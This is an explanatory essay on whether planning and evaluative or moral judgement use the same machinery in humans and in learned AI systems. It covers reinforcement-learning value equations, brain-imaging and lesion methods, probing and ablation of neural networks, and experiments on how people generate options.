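# Whether humans and learned systems share planning and value-judgement machinery

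## What planning, evaluation and shared machinery mean

Planning is choosing between courses of action by representing their consequences. Evaluative judgement is assigning worth to an outcome, option or act, and includes judging an act morally right or wrong. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city does both. She imagines where each choice would lead, weighs how good the results would be, and may also ask whether it would be wrong to leave an ailing parent behind. Cognitive scientists want to know whether planning and evaluation use the same mechanisms, partly overlapping ones, or separate ones that exchange information. The question also applies to artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples or trial and error instead of following a programmer's rules. AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, used such networks to propose moves and judge positions.

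These terms need to be defined first, because on one reading humans and learned systems share this machinery by definition, while on the others whether they share it is an open empirical question.

### Planning as search through a tree

Most models of human planning describe it as search through a decision tree, according to the review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026). Each node of the tree is a state, or a situation the planner could be in, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. The root is the present situation. Steps have rewards, which can be negative, and a path from the root to a tip is a complete course of action.

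Such trees grow very fast. With K options at each decision, there are K to the power N possible sequences of N decisions. Three choices between two options give 8 sequences, and eight such choices give 256. In chess, each player has thirty-odd moves available per turn, so looking three moves ahead for each side means roughly 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million. Kuperwajs and colleagues favour a simpler game for research, a version of tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 9 board in which players try to get four tokens in a row, but even that has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Nobody examines a tree of that size, so people cut branches off early (pruning) and think of only some of the options in the first place.

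To compare the actions at the root, a planner needs a number for each. The usual equation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to collect reward:

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

Here s is the current state and a is a possible action. Taking that action gives an immediate reward r and leads to a new state s′. V(s′) is the value of the new state, meaning the total future reward the planner can expect from there. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later reward, which counts in full when γ = 1. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. If the action could lead to several states, the planner averages the right-hand side over them, weighting each by its probability. V(s′) equals the highest Q among the actions available in s′, if the planner will choose the best action there. The equation therefore applies again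 at the next step, and the planner calculates values from the tips of the tree back to the root.

Take a tree with two options. Option A costs 70 and then pays 140. Option B pays 20 and then another 20. The amounts come from Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, whose volunteers moved between six states by pressing one of two keys and faced much larger trees than this one. With γ at 1,

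Q(A) = −70 + 140 = 70

Q(B) = 20 + 20 = 40

and A is the better choice. A chooser who looks only at the first step sees −70 against 20 and takes B. So does a very impatient one: A comes to −70 + 140γ and B to 20 + 20γ, the two are equal at γ = 0.75, and below that B is ahead. The consequences in the tree are the same in every case. What differs is how far along them the chooser looks and how much a later gain counts.

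### The link that holds by definition

A planner could predict every consequence of actions A and B in perfect detail, but it couldn't choose between them without a way to rank the results. Kuperwajs and colleagues include this ranking in their glossary, which defines planning as simulating the consequences of possible actions and selecting the one with the highest expected value. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, similarly states that every method that plans by searching through states computes values as a step towards a better policy, which is the rule that assigns actions to states.

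Even planners that seem to do without evaluation appear to rely on some form of it. A route-finder that stops at the first path to the exit adds up no rewards, but it still sorts paths into those that reach the exit and those that do not, which is a score with two values. Some theorists treat planning as probabilistic inference. They assume a high return and work out which actions would probably have produced it, so the return is still part of the calculation.

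So any planner evaluates by definition, at least in this thin sense, and we learn nothing about brains or networks from the claim that planning involves evaluation. A chooser can also evaluate without planning.

### Values worked out and values stored

Model-based and model-free learners estimate the value of actions differently. A model-based learner acquires a model of its environment, a record of which action leads where and with what reward, and uses it to work out values as it needs them. Each result is a context-specific value, an estimate for the present case. A model-free learner keeps no such record. For each action in each state it stores a cached value, an estimate of how good the action has usually been, so it can value a familiar option without imagining the outcome. After every experience it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γV(s′), the reward received plus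 the discounted value of the next state. Looking up a cached value is faster than working one out from a model, but only the model-based method can handle situations that the learner has never met.

The two learners respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose both know A well and value it at 70, and the organisers then cancel the final payment of 140 and announce the change. The model-based learner changes one entry in its model, recomputes A as −70 and chooses B. The model-free learner has no model to update, so it can't use the announcement. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, its first unpaid trip through A lowers the stored value of the second state from 140 to 126 but leaves A at 70. The second trip lowers A to 68.6. A falls below B's value of 40 only after nine trips, each costing 70.

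Evidence that people use both model-free and model-based learning comes largely from the two-step task. A participant chooses between two stimuli, each of which usually leads to one set of second-stage options and occasionally to another. A second choice then pays money with odds that drift over time. When a reward follows a rare transition, a model-free learner repeats its first choice because that choice ended well, while a model-based learner switches because the other first choice leads to the rewarded options more often. The original study found a mixture of the two patterns, but Kuperwajs and colleagues report doubts about this evidence: more sophisticated model-free learning could produce the apparently model-based pattern, and planning with mistaken beliefs about the task could produce the apparently model-free one. It is safer to treat the two as different computations than as separate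 systems in the brain.

Some computations fit neither description well. The successor representation stores, for each state, how often the learner can expect to visit every later state, and combines those expectations with a separate record of rewards to calculate the state's value. Cancelling the 140 in the reward record therefore lowers the value of A to −70 at once, with no step-by-step search.

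### Three things called evaluative judgement

"Evaluation" is a broad term. *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, an account by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute of a talk by DeepMind's Julia Haas, describes her proposal that the mind is fundamentally evaluative. In her view, it attributes value to concrete things such as food and fire and to abstract ones such as equality and justice, and selects what to attend to on that basis. She may well be right, but using the same word for valuing food and valuing justice does not establish whether one mechanism handles both. The account's claim about morality is also conditional, since it suggests that if value attribution supports moral judgement, artificial agents that learn from reward might be able to learn morality too.

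This section distinguishes three activities. Scoring an outcome means putting a worth on a result or a state, such as the 140 at the end of option A or the position on the board after a chess move. Scoring one's own option means putting a worth on an action one could take now, as Q(s, a) does. Judging an act right or wrong means giving a verdict on conduct. The judge need not be choosing anything, since the act may be someone else's, long past or fictional. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) asked people in a scanner to press a key to indicate which of two pictures showed the more severe moral violation, a task that did not require them to plan a course of action.

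In the A/B example, these judgements diverge if the 70 for option A is taken from a stranger's wallet without consent. The chooser then pays nothing and collects 140, so A beats B by 140 to 40. If she counts the stranger's loss as her own, A is worth 70 and still wins. Many people would nevertheless call A theft, and wrong. Adding a penalty to the tree for the theft itself, say 100, lowers A to −30, and the search then picks B, in line with the moral judgement. But the search receives that penalty as an input, and it is disputed whether the penalty comes from the machinery that scores ordinary outcomes.

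One answer is that moral verdicts are scores for options, like those used in other decisions. *Models of morality* applies the distinction between model-based and model-free methods to moral cases, and describes two ways of reaching a verdict. A tree search favours whichever act leads to the best outcomes. A cached value is attached to an act in its context, based on what such acts have led to before, and is high for pushing a door and low for pushing a person. The low value would count against pushing a person even when the push would do more good than harm. If this account is right, some moral judgements use tree search and others don't. Neither method requires the common currency hypothesis, which holds that the brain puts moral and other value on one scale.

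### What "the same machinery" could mean

Marr (1982), who studied vision, argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because the order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the bill, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The middle level is the algorithm and the representation it works on. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101, and a method that works well in one notation may work badly in another. Multiplication, for example, is hard with Roman numerals. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the algorithm. A child who adds from right to left and carries the one may be following the same algorithm as the register on entirely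 different hardware.

Marr held that these levels constrain each other only loosely. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that the middle level adds anything to a sufficiently detailed account of the neurons. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) reply in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that one pattern of organisation can produce the same result in quite different components, provided they are related in the right way, and that a list of the components omits this pattern. If they are right, showing that humans and learned systems are the same at one level does not settle whether they are the same at the others.

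Shared machinery means one mechanism doing causal work in both planning and evaluation. With Marr's levels in hand, the loose phrase "they share machinery" breaks up into four different claims:

- Same algorithm: both activities go through the same steps, whatever carries the steps out.
- Same representation: both use information in the same format, for instance a single scale of value.
- Same physical parts: the same neurons, or the same units and connections in an artificial network, do the work in both.
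- Separate parts that exchange results: one mechanism scores, another builds plans, and the scores travel between them. People often call this sharing, but communication is a better word for it.

The list excludes sameness at the level of the problem because two systems can solve the same problem with different mechanisms, as a child and a cash register do when they add. Similarly, the fact that planning and moral judgement both concern what is good doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

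A pocket calculator passes the first three tests. It adds 20 and 20 with the same circuit, method and number format whether its owner is counting dollars or miles, and a fault in the carrying step would cause errors in both. The machinery is fully shared even though the two uses have only arithmetic in common. But an owner who used two identical calculators, one for prices and one for distances, would get the same answers, so the answers alone can't show whether one circuit or two produced them.

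Two programs on separate chips can use the same sorting algorithm, one to order a shop's invoices by amount and the other to order a library's books by title. Their representations differ, numbers in one and letters in the other, and they have no physical parts in common. Damaging the first chip would leave the second working, but a mistake in the algorithm would affect both programs. Whether the programs "share machinery" depends on whether the term refers to algorithms, representations or physical parts.

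Nervous systems may contain both arrangements. To hold the eyes in place, the brain must turn signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position, which amounts to mathematical integration. Bechtel and Shagrir describe the hypothesis that a single circuit does this for three kinds of eye movement: those that compensate for head turns, quick jumps of gaze, and smooth pursuit of a target. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the network for horizontal movements appears to lie in two small clusters of cells in the brainstem. This would be the calculator's arrangement. Zhu and colleagues report something closer to the two chips. One mathematical model of how evidence builds up to a decision fitted both moral choices and choices about the size of pictures, but the brain activity that tracked the difficulty of the choice differed between the two.

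Engineered systems are easier to classify because anyone can read the code. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* describes Dyna-Q, a simple learning program that keeps one table of action values and updates it after each real step. The program then picks remembered situations, uses its model of the world to generate what would follow, and applies the same update rule to these imagined steps. Learning from experience and planning therefore share an algorithm and a representation. The chapter describes them as sharing "almost all the same machinery", the exception being the model, which only planning needs. In a small maze, the program needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route without planning, and three runs with fifty imagined steps for every real one.

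The model that Kuperwajs and colleagues present for four-in-a-row has a different layout. One component scores a position by adding up weighted features of the board, such as partial patterns that lead towards a win. Another grows the search tree, sends each new position to the scorer and carries the result back towards the root. A programmer could replace the scorer without changing the search. This separability is the fourth claim on the list, but the definition of planning does not require it, and a design with no such boundary would satisfy the definition just as well. The model's success in predicting people's moves does not show that the brain has the same boundary. Marr warned against reading algorithms off neurons too quickly, and it is no safer to infer a layout of neurons from a successful algorithm.

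Even if every planner scores the outcomes it finds, two factual questions remain open. The first is whether the same mechanism predicts consequences and scores them. The second is whether the mechanism that scores outcomes during a search also produces judgements that need no plan, especially the judgement that someone else's act was wrong. Each question has to be answered separately for algorithm, representation and physical parts.

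## How a claim of shared machinery is tested

Researchers cannot observe a mechanism directly, so they look for indirect evidence that planning and evaluation share one. They record where the brain is active during each, study how brain damage affects each, compare people's scores on tasks that test each, and check whether the same equations describe both kinds of choice. Any of these methods can wrongly suggest a shared mechanism, and most can also miss a real one.

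### Overlapping brain activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It gives one signal for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. Researchers scan people during a planning task and during a similar control task that requires no planning, then mark the voxels where the signal is stronger during planning. They do the same for evaluation and look for voxels marked in both cases.

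Suppose a voxel contains 1,000 neurons (real ones contain far more). Planning activates 100 of them and evaluation activates a different 100. If every active neuron adds one unit to the signal, both tasks raise it by 100. The voxel appears on both maps and the overlap is complete, yet no neuron is active in both tasks. The scan would look the same if both tasks activated the same 100 neurons. Overlap shows that the two kinds of activity occur close together, which is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that they share neurons.

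Researchers often go a step further and name the process behind the activity. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), for example, is a frontal region closely tied to valuation. If it becomes active while people judge a moral case, it is tempting to conclude that they are putting a value on something. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this step reverse inference, because it runs backwards from an active region to a mental process. As a deduction it is invalid unless the region is active only when that process occurs. It can still count as evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its weight:

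odds after the scan = odds before the scan × P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

Poldrack estimated the last factor for Broca's area, a left frontal region associated with language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in the region. Activity fell inside it in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8.5%). The ratio is about 2.3, which by convention counts as weak evidence. Seeing the activation should raise someone's confidence that a task involved language from 50% to 69%, or from 20% to only 36%. People usually turn to reverse inference when they have little other reason to expect the process.

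Smaller regions gave better evidence, with a ratio of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. The categories in such databases also limit the method. The database Poldrack used had cognition headings that included reasoning and memory but not planning, so it could not have supplied the number that a claim about planning needs. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) describes a later approach, which pools many more studies and trains programs to predict the mental process from the whole brain's activity. But the problem remains. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) objects that a leading theory of moral judgement rests on reverse inferences from regions that take part in many processes.

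Henson (2006) recommends reasoning in the other direction, which he calls forward inference. If one theory holds that two tasks use the same processes and a rival holds that they differ in at least one, a qualitative difference in brain activity favours the rival. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* points out that this assumes different regions within the comparison do not carry out the same process, as two identical calculators would. The method also makes separate processes easier to support than shared ones. Many possible differences could support the theory of separate processes, while the theory of shared processes has to rely on finding no difference, which may happen only because the experiment is small or noisy.

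### Pattern analysis and cross-decoding

Overlap maps record only whether each voxel is active, but the relative strength of the signals across voxels contains more information. If one voxel holds 120 planning neurons and 80 evaluation neurons, and its neighbour holds 80 and 120, then planning produces signals of 120 and 80, and evaluation produces 80 and 120. Both voxels respond to both tasks, and the average signal is 100 for each task, but the two tasks produce opposite patterns.

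Researchers use such differences to train a classifier, a program that learns a weight for every voxel, to tell two conditions apart. In cross-decoding, they train it on one task and test it on another. For example, they might train a classifier to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones using brain activity recorded while people plan, then test whether it can distinguish mild wrongs from serious ones using activity recorded while people judge. Success would mean that the two tasks produce patterns with something in common.

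*Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (Woo, Koban and colleagues, 2014) used pattern analysis to test the influential claim that social rejection hurts because it uses the brain's representation of physical pain. The 60 participants had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. On some trials they looked at a photograph of the former partner or of a friend, and on others they felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the forearm. They rated the painful heat and the former partner as about equally distressing. Both raised activity in the same regions, including the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, which researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain.

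The patterns for pain and rejection were different, and the correlation between the two sets of classifier weights was −0.04. In people whose scans were not used to train it, the pain classifier told heat from warmth with 92% accuracy, but it scored only 59% on photographs of former partners versus friends, which was not significantly better than chance. The rejection classifier scored 80% on the photographs and 59% on heat versus warmth. The same team had earlier reported overlapping activity in 40 of these participants and interpreted it as a shared representation. They attribute their change of mind to the finer analysis, not to the 20 extra participants.

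The design helped produce this result, because Woo and colleagues trained the whole-brain pain classifier to separate heat from every other condition, including the one with the former partner. Anything that pain and rejection had in common was therefore of little use to it. Their searches of small spheres of brain tissue are more persuasive, because they trained each classifier only against its own control condition. In these searches, whether pain and rejection "share a representation" depended on the brain region. The classifiers still failed on the other experience in the cingulate and insula, but they succeeded in some other regions, including the striatum and the right temporoparietal junction.

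The results count against a single process, such as general alarm, explaining both patterns. If rejection triggered that process too weakly to show up in the pain pattern, it should also have affected the rejection pattern less than pain did, but it affected it more. Woo and colleagues call this test separate modifiability, meaning that each manipulation changes its own pattern but not the other. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar separation between feeling pain and watching someone else in pain.

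Successful transfer is harder to interpret than failure. If every voxel held 100 planning neurons and 100 evaluation neurons, the patterns for the two tasks would match and cross-decoding would work perfectly, even though no neuron served both. Woo and colleagues accept this limit, since fMRI combines the activity of many neurons. A classifier can also transfer for reasons unrelated to planning or evaluation. For example, if bad outcomes in the planning task and serious wrongs in the judging task both hold people's attention longer, the classifier may have learned to detect attention.

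### What damage can separate

Brain imaging records activity that accompanies a task, whereas damage can reveal what the task needs. In a dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. The two abilities may still share a mechanism if the damage left enough of it intact for the easier task. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a bad knee that allows walking but not running, though both use the knee.

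A patient can appear to have lost a separate planning mechanism even if planning and evaluation draw on one resource. If planning needs 70% of that resource and evaluation needs 40%, an injury that leaves 50% would abolish planning and spare evaluation. A worse injury that leaves 30% would abolish both. No level of the resource would spare planning and abolish evaluation, so a patient with that profile would rule this explanation out. Two patients with opposite profiles form a double dissociation, which psychologists long treated as the best behavioural evidence that two abilities depend on separate modules.

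Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, showed that opposite profiles can also come from one connected network. He analysed a model of reading from Plaut and Shallice's (1993) *Deep Dyslexia*, developed to study a disorder in which patients make errors of meaning, such as reading RIVER as "ocean". The network computed a word's meaning from its spelling, then its pronunciation from the meaning. Feed-forward connections produced a first approximation to the meaning, and recurrent connections, which loop back to the units for meaning, refined it. The network used the same pathways for concrete and abstract words.

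Concrete and abstract words used both the feed-forward and the recurrent connections in the network, but not equally. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so the recurrent connections helped them more and they depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. By the usual reasoning, these results would prove that the two kinds of words have separate modules, but the network had no such modules.

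Malharin and colleagues repeated the exercise in a simpler network, with a spelling layer connected directly to a meaning layer. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of either the connections from spelling to meaning or the recurrent connections. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words, so damage to one set of connections produced both profiles. When they damaged the recurrent connections, only the concrete deficit appeared, so even this simple network had developed some division of labour.

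The damage usually impaired both kinds of word, so these were differences of degree. Neuropsychologists often accept such uneven impairments as dissociations in patients too. Among enough patients with equally large injuries, some will by chance be noticeably worse at one kind of word and others at the other kind, so Plaut warned against relying on single cases. Recovery can widen the gap. When Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a reading network and then retrained it, a slight extra difficulty with rare, irregularly spelled words grew into a strong dissociation.

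A convincing double dissociation between planning and evaluation would show that the two draw unequally on at least two parts of the system, but not that one of those parts is a planner and the other an evaluator. The psychologist Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a general method for uncovering cognitive structure, and that each pattern of deficits has to be weighed with the other evidence. Even a single dissociation can count against a detailed theory. For example, some patients can still read familiar words but not invented ones, which is hard to explain with certain network models of reading.

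Losing both abilities after a brain injury is no more reliable as evidence that they share machinery. An injury that destroyed the voxel with 100 planning neurons and 100 separate evaluation neurons would abolish both abilities. Real injuries also cut the fibres that link a region to others. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, say this makes it hard to isolate what the hippocampus or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does by itself, because the two are connected, although patients with damage to one can behave quite differently from patients with damage to the other.

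### Individual differences and simultaneous tasks

If one mechanism serves both activities, people who have a good one should do well at both. Researchers can test this by giving many people a planning task and an evaluation task and correlating the scores. But people also differ in alertness and motivation, and in how well they understand instructions. Suppose each planning score is the sum of alertness and a planning skill, and each evaluation score is the sum of alertness and an unrelated evaluation skill. If all three vary equally and independently from person to person, the two scores correlate at

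1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

although the two skills have nothing to do with each other. Adding a third task that needs alertness but neither skill lets researchers estimate this common part and remove it. A low correlation is ambiguous too, because a shared mechanism that works about equally well in everyone produces no differences to correlate.

Adding brain activity to the comparison doesn't necessarily help. *Using Decision Models to Enhance Investigations of Individual Differences in Cognitive Neuroscience* cites a study of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of words that may spell a different colour. Slow responses went with more activity in frontoparietal areas in older adults but in the default mode network in younger adults, so the same slow response can evidently have more than one source.

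Interference between tasks can test whether planning and evaluation share machinery within one person. The experimenter has someone plan a route while rating how good or bad a series of outcomes is, then compares performance with each task done alone. If both tasks need the same limited-capacity mechanism, performance on at least one should drop. It may also drop because both tasks use the eyes, the response keys and short-term memory. A useful control replaces the ratings with an equally hard task that involves no evaluation, such as judging the lengths of lines. Only a larger drop with the ratings than with the line task suggests that planning and evaluation share something specific to them.

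Even that extra interference needs careful interpretation. Planning includes scoring possible outcomes, so some competition between planning and rating outcomes is expected by definition. Judging past acts that call for no decision is a more informative second task. A lack of interference is also weak evidence that the machinery is separate. If planning takes 50% of a mechanism's capacity and rating takes 30%, the mechanism can do both at once without loss. People can also switch quickly between tasks that they appear to do at the same time.

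### When one model fits both tasks

A computational model describes a procedure in equations and uses them to predict choices, and sometimes response times. If one model fits both planning and evaluation, that supports the claim that they use the same algorithm. It doesn't show whether they use the same brain tissue, since two separate chips can run the same sorting algorithm. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues treated a shared algorithm and shared tissue as separate conclusions when they compared moral and perceptual choices.

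Model comparison can only pick the best of the candidates that researchers tried, so the case for a shared algorithm depends on how good those candidates were. Different algorithms can also produce nearly the same choices, as the disputes over the two-step task showed, and a flexible model may fit both tasks because it would fit almost anything. A more demanding test estimates a person's parameters from her planning and uses them, unchanged, to predict her evaluations. One parameter might be how heavily she weighs losses against gains. If the number estimated from her planning predicts her evaluations better than the average person's number does, the tasks probably share more than the general form of an equation.

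### From brains to artificial networks

Each of these methods has a counterpart for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit rather than blurred voxels. A probe, which is a simple model trained to read some quantity from the network's internal activity, is the counterpart of decoding. Ablation removes or silences units or connections, as a lesion does in a brain. Steering changes the network's internal activity, as electrical stimulation does in a brain. Researchers can also make many copies of a network, damage each differently and keep the original intact.

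A successful probe shows that the quantity is present in the network's activity, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network might have two internal units, h₁ and h₂, and an output of 3h₁ + 0h₂. If h₂ happens to equal the value of the best available move, a probe can read that value perfectly, yet changing h₂ has no effect on the output because its weight is zero. It is easier to mistake presence for use in real networks, because information about value may be spread over thousands of units, only some of which influence the output. The probe may also do part of the computation itself. If one unit records the money coming in and another the money going out, a probe can learn to subtract one from the other and report a profit that the network never calculates.

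This gap between what can be decoded and what a system uses appears in working systems. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) could often read from language models which action was better at moments when the models chose a worse one. Steering the models along the direction the probe had found had limited and inconsistent effects. The same caution applies to cross-decoding in brains. If a classifier trained on planning also works on moral judgement, that shows an outside observer could use the shared pattern, but the rest of the brain may not use it.

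Ablation and steering test more directly whether a network uses a mechanism. But removing a unit may have no effect if another unit does the same job, even when the network normally relies on the one removed. A large effect may mean only that the change disrupted everything downstream. Strong steering can push activity into a range the network never reaches by itself, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it ordinarily works. Researchers therefore compare the intended change with a random one of the same size and check that the effect grows steadily with the strength of the steering.

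### Matched tasks, one intervention, two measurements

The strongest feasible test combines these methods. It needs tasks that differ only in whether they require planning or evaluation, an intervention that targets one of these functions, and a measurement of both functions.

The experimenter first matches the planning and evaluation trials, because otherwise any difference in the results could come from the pictures, the key presses or the difficulty. In a planning trial, a participant might see two opening moves, work out where each leads and choose between them. In an evaluation trial, she would see two finished results on the same screen and choose the better one with the same keys. To study moral judgement, the experimenter would show two completed acts and ask which was worse. The trials should also be equally difficult. In the earlier example, the shared resource was at 50%, so planning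 failed because it needed 70%, while evaluation still worked because it needed only 40%. If the experimenter makes the evaluation trials harder until they also need 70%, both fail and the false dissociation disappears.

The intervention then targets whatever earlier work has linked to one function, at several strengths, and the experimenter records performance on both tasks. A second experiment targets the other function. One further step is important because planners need scores. When planning fails, the experimenter can supply the scores from outside, for instance by printing the worth of each final outcome on the screen, and see whether planning recovers. The main possibilities predict different results:

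| Arrangement | After disrupting planning | After disrupting evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism predicts and scores | Both tasks suffer | Both tasks suffer, and supplied scores don't restore planning |
| Separate parts exchange scores | Planning suffers, evaluation survives | Both tasks suffer, and supplied scores restore planning |
| The planner has a scorer of its own | Planning suffers, evaluation survives | Evaluation suffers, planning survives |

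Both tasks suffer when evaluation fails, so without the supplied scores, researchers could easily mistake a break in communication for damage to a shared mechanism. Asking participants where each move leads also helps. Someone who predicts every consequence correctly but chooses badly can probably still search through the moves and has lost the ability to score them.

In people, only part of this is practical. Researchers can't choose where injuries occur, and stimulation from outside the skull affects a great many neurons at once. In an artificial network, researchers can run every step, and can also copy internal activity from one trial into another. For example, they could take the activity that represents a high score in an evaluation trial and insert it at a poor branch in a planning trial. If the network now prefers that branch, and random activity of the same size has no such effect,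 then planning can use scores in the format that evaluation uses. To find out whether the same units normally produce the scores in both tasks, the researchers would still have to ablate those units and measure both tasks again.

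## How evaluation guides human plan search

Researchers can learn a good deal about planning from people's choices alone, including when value influences the search. Experiments suggest that value affects which options come to mind, which branches of the decision tree people follow, how far ahead they look, and which action they pick. If people built complete plans before evaluating them, value would affect only the last of these. Experiments also suggest that the value that brings an option to mind often differs from the value that determines whether people choose it.

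### Which options come to mind

Most experiments on decision-making give participants a fixed list of options, but in everyday life people usually have to think of their own. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) give the example of someone who has just missed a train and has to think of ways to spend the wait. Nobody in that position lists every possible act, such as buying seven cans of tomatoes or buying eight. Kalis and colleagues argue that options usually carry an "evaluative load" from the moment they come to mind.

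In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that people use cached values to generate a few candidates, then work out context-specific values for those candidates only. Someone planning a dinner might think of steak because guests have usually liked it, then reject it because tonight's guest is a vegetarian.

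A simulation first tested whether it helps to shortlist actions by their cached values and then evaluate only those in context. Each simulated agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up cached values took no time, evaluating one action for the present context took 1 unit, and carrying out an action took 25. An agent that evaluated every action always found the best one but had time to act only once. An agent that relied on cached values alone could act 41 times. The hybrid agent took the K actions with the highest cached values, evaluated each for the present context and carried out the best of them.

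The best K depended on how closely the two kinds of value agreed. When they agreed perfectly, cached values alone were enough. At correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best sets held between 2 and 12 actions. A rough calculation for a correlation of 0.5 shows why. Values in the simulation averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so an agent that uses only cached values earns about 1.6 per action, or 66 over 41 actions. An agent that considers five candidates spends 30 units on each decision and acts only 34 times, but it earns about 2.4 per action, or a little over 80 in total. If it picked the five candidates at random, it would earn about 40. The exhaustive agent acts only once and earns 3.2.

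The hybrid's advantage depends partly on how long actions take. When actions took very little time and the two values were highly correlated, cached values alone did better than the hybrid. With only 20 possible actions, each slow to carry out, evaluating all of them did nearly as well as the hybrid.

Morris and colleagues then ran nine experiments to see whether people work this way. They recruited 5,725 people in the United States and analysed data from 3,972 after exclusions. In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose something to cook. Afterwards they listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected immediately, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the situation.

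General liking predicted which foods came to mind (standardised β = 0.47) much better than fit to the situation did (standardised β = 0.16). Of the foods people thought of, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 49% for fit.

In the final choice, however, fit strongly predicted which of the listed foods a person chose, and general liking did not. Of the chosen foods, 85% scored above the midpoint for fit and only 3% scored below it. If anything, people were slightly less likely to choose the foods they liked best, but this tendency was not statistically significant.

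Two further experiments produced similar results. In one, participants cooked for a friend with similar restrictions and would not eat the food themselves, yet their own general liking still predicted which dishes they thought of (β = 0.57, against 0.17 for fit). The other also asked how often people ate each food, in case familiarity explained the effect of liking. Liking still predicted what came to mind more strongly than frequency did (β = 0.34, against 0.12). In this experiment the effect of fit on the final choice narrowly missed significance, so the evidence is a little less consistent for choice than for what people thought of.

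People have a lifetime of associations with food, so Morris and colleagues also ran an experiment with newly learned values. Participants learned over 132 trials that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, for a bonus ranging from 1 cent for A to 26 cents for Z. May was the best answer, at 25 cents. The instructions made clear that the points from the first stage were now irrelevant.

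In three experiments, months that had been worth more points were still more likely to come to mind, but the effect was small (β = 0.23, 0.15 and 0.28). After a month came to mind, its old points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it, while the alphabetical position of its third letter had a very large effect. The third experiment also varied how often participants had picked a given month during training, which had no clear effect on what came to mind.

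The least valuable months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, so extreme values may be more memorable. A seventh experiment, with 1,787 participants in the analysis, tested this by making half of them lose points instead of gaining them. If extremeness alone explained the pattern, the months with the largest losses should have come to mind most often, but they did not. However, higher-valued months had no clear advantage in the loss group either, so the evidence that cached value guides what people think of is stronger for gains than for losses.

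The last two experiments reversed the question. Some people tried to name the dinner they would least want, while others named the dinner they would most want. Liked foods intruded in the first group over six times as often as disliked foods did in the second. A version with months gave a similar but less secure result, since only one of its two rounds of data collection was significant on its own. If people simply used value as a search term, they should be able to reverse it, as a car buyer can switch from looking above $20,000 to looking below. The intrusions suggest a habit of thought that people can't easily turn off.

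### How far to trust the reports

These findings depend on people remembering what they thought of. Morris and colleagues asked afterwards because having people think aloud might change the decision. In a pilot study, they gave 599 people between 5 and 25 seconds to choose a meal. People reported 3.7 foods on average, and an extra 20 seconds added about 0.7 foods. The number of foods reported therefore increased with time, as expected, but this doesn't show that the reports are complete or unbiased.

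Biased memory is a bigger problem here than incomplete memory. Suppose liked and disliked foods come to mind equally often, but people later remember 80% of the liked ones and 50% of the disliked ones. About 62% of the remembered foods would then be liked, even though liking had no effect on which foods came to mind. The bias would have to be far larger to explain the first dinner experiment, where people reported five times as many foods above the midpoint for liking as below it. However, the analysis assumed that people know equal numbers of dishes they like and dislike. Most people probably know more that they like, which would also raise the ratio.

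The experiments with months avoid the second problem, since there are exactly twelve options and their values are random, but they may still have the first. Participants saw each month and said yes or no when asked if it had come to mind, and a month that had recently earned them many points may have felt familiar for that reason. Even a modest bias could produce effects as small as the ones reported. Final answers offer a check that doesn't rely on memory. If the hypothesis is right, people should miss May more often when it was worth few points in training.

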